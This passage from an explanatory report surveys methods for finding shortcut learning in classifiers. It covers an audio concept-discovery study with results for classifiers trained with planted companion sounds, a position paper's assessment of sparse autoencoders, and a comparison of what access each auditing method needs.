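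The maps need careful reading because a square also adds to the alignment if both models rank it lower than expected. The method requires a suspected attribute and balanced data labelled for that attribute. Comparing group accuracies on such data would already reveal a problem, so the method mainly helps locate the shortcut within images and identify which images it affects.

### Putting audio shortcuts into words

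Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe a method that needs no suspected cue and only the classifier's outputs. It works in four steps:

1. The method divides a recording into segments of 100 milliseconds, silences different combinations of them, and estimates how much each segment affects the output.
2. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest.
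3. Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, each describe what remains.
4. For each of the six models, a language model summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six models produced it.

The researchers trained five classifiers on data in which one sound always came with a companion sound, such as applause with laughter. They trained five "clean" classifiers on recordings without the companion. The table shows how each classifier's score changed between test recordings with the companion and test recordings without it. The score is the average of the share of target recordings that the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it correctly left out of the target class.

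| Sound and companion | Classifier trained with the companion | Clean classifier | Concepts for the classifier trained with the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.899 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.821 → 0.856 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 → 0.713 | 0.845 → 0.762 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
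| Car, male speech | 0.897 → 0.767 | 0.813 → 0.807 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 → 0.579 | 0.829 → 0.829 | Speaking, water splashing |

Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse without the companion, which Bolaños and colleagues take as evidence of a learned shortcut. The two tests used different recordings of the target sound, so the recordings without the companion might have been harder. The clean classifiers help to check this. For birds, the clean classifier's score also fell by 0.083, so harder recordings may account for nearly half of the other classifier's fall of 0.176. Harder recordings cannot explain the falls for applause, cars and liquids.

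The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, in the bird classifier, it produced only "continuous sound", although one of the six audio-language models identified wind. It found no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the method never produced a planted companion for a classifier that did not rely on it. But for the clean applause classifier, it also produced "beep" and "explosion". They think "explosion" was a mistaken description of applause. Half of the explained recordings contained music, which can sound like a beep when cut short. An auditor who had not built the dataset would have to investigate both concepts. Four of the six models supported "beep", the same number as for "speaking", which was a real shortcut.

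Like *UNMASK*, the method uses language models to describe possible cues, but it has no verification step. Someone would still have to remove the laughter from recordings of applause, or add it to other recordings, to confirm the suspected cue.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a *sparse autoencoder*, researchers might not need to name a concept before testing for it. This second network rewrites a model's internal representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Ideally, each number stands for one concept, such as snow or laughter, and a person can work out which one by looking at the inputs that make the number nonzero.

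In their May 2026 position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues see some promise in this. Earlier studies found sparse autoencoders useful with small or corrupted datasets, especially when the spurious cue was simple, and they may also help to find mislabelled examples. But the autoencoders often failed on data from a different source, which is where relying on a shortcut causes errors.

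The concepts also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. In one study, an autoencoder trained on conversations contained a feature for a language model refusing to answer, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders do not yet meet their standard of reproducibility.

Another of their examples applies to shortcuts. If all the doctors in a dataset are men and all the men are doctors, a feature that is active for them could mean "doctor" or "man". If wolves and snow always appeared together in a collection, a feature that is active for them would be just as ambiguous.

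Lee and colleagues report no new experiments, and most of the research they cite on sparse autoencoders concerns language models and dates from 2024 or earlier. Their assessment may not apply to newer autoencoders or to image classifiers.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the classifier | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maps made by covering parts of the input, such as LIME | Outputs | Inputs that contain the cue |
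| Gradient maps | Internals | Inputs that contain the cue |
| TCAV | Internals | Examples of the suspected cue |
| Influence functions | Internals | Training data and a test input that contains the cue |
| Training feature attribution | Internals | Training data |
| Shortcut groups | Internals | A suspected attribute and balanced, labelled data to train two more models |
| Audio concepts | Outputs | Recordings that contain the cue, and several audio-language models |
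| Sparse autoencoders | Internals | Many inputs, and a person to interpret the features |

An outside auditor of a commercial service, like those who tested the gender classifiers, could use only methods that need just the classifier's outputs. Those methods fail if none of the auditor's inputs contains the cue. The developer can also search the training data, which must contain a cue such as the red square if the classifier learned it there.

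The spurious score also requires only the classifier's outputs. If an explanation method suggests a cue that people can add to an input, such as a tag or laughter, even an outside auditor can add it to ordinary inputs and count how many outputs change.
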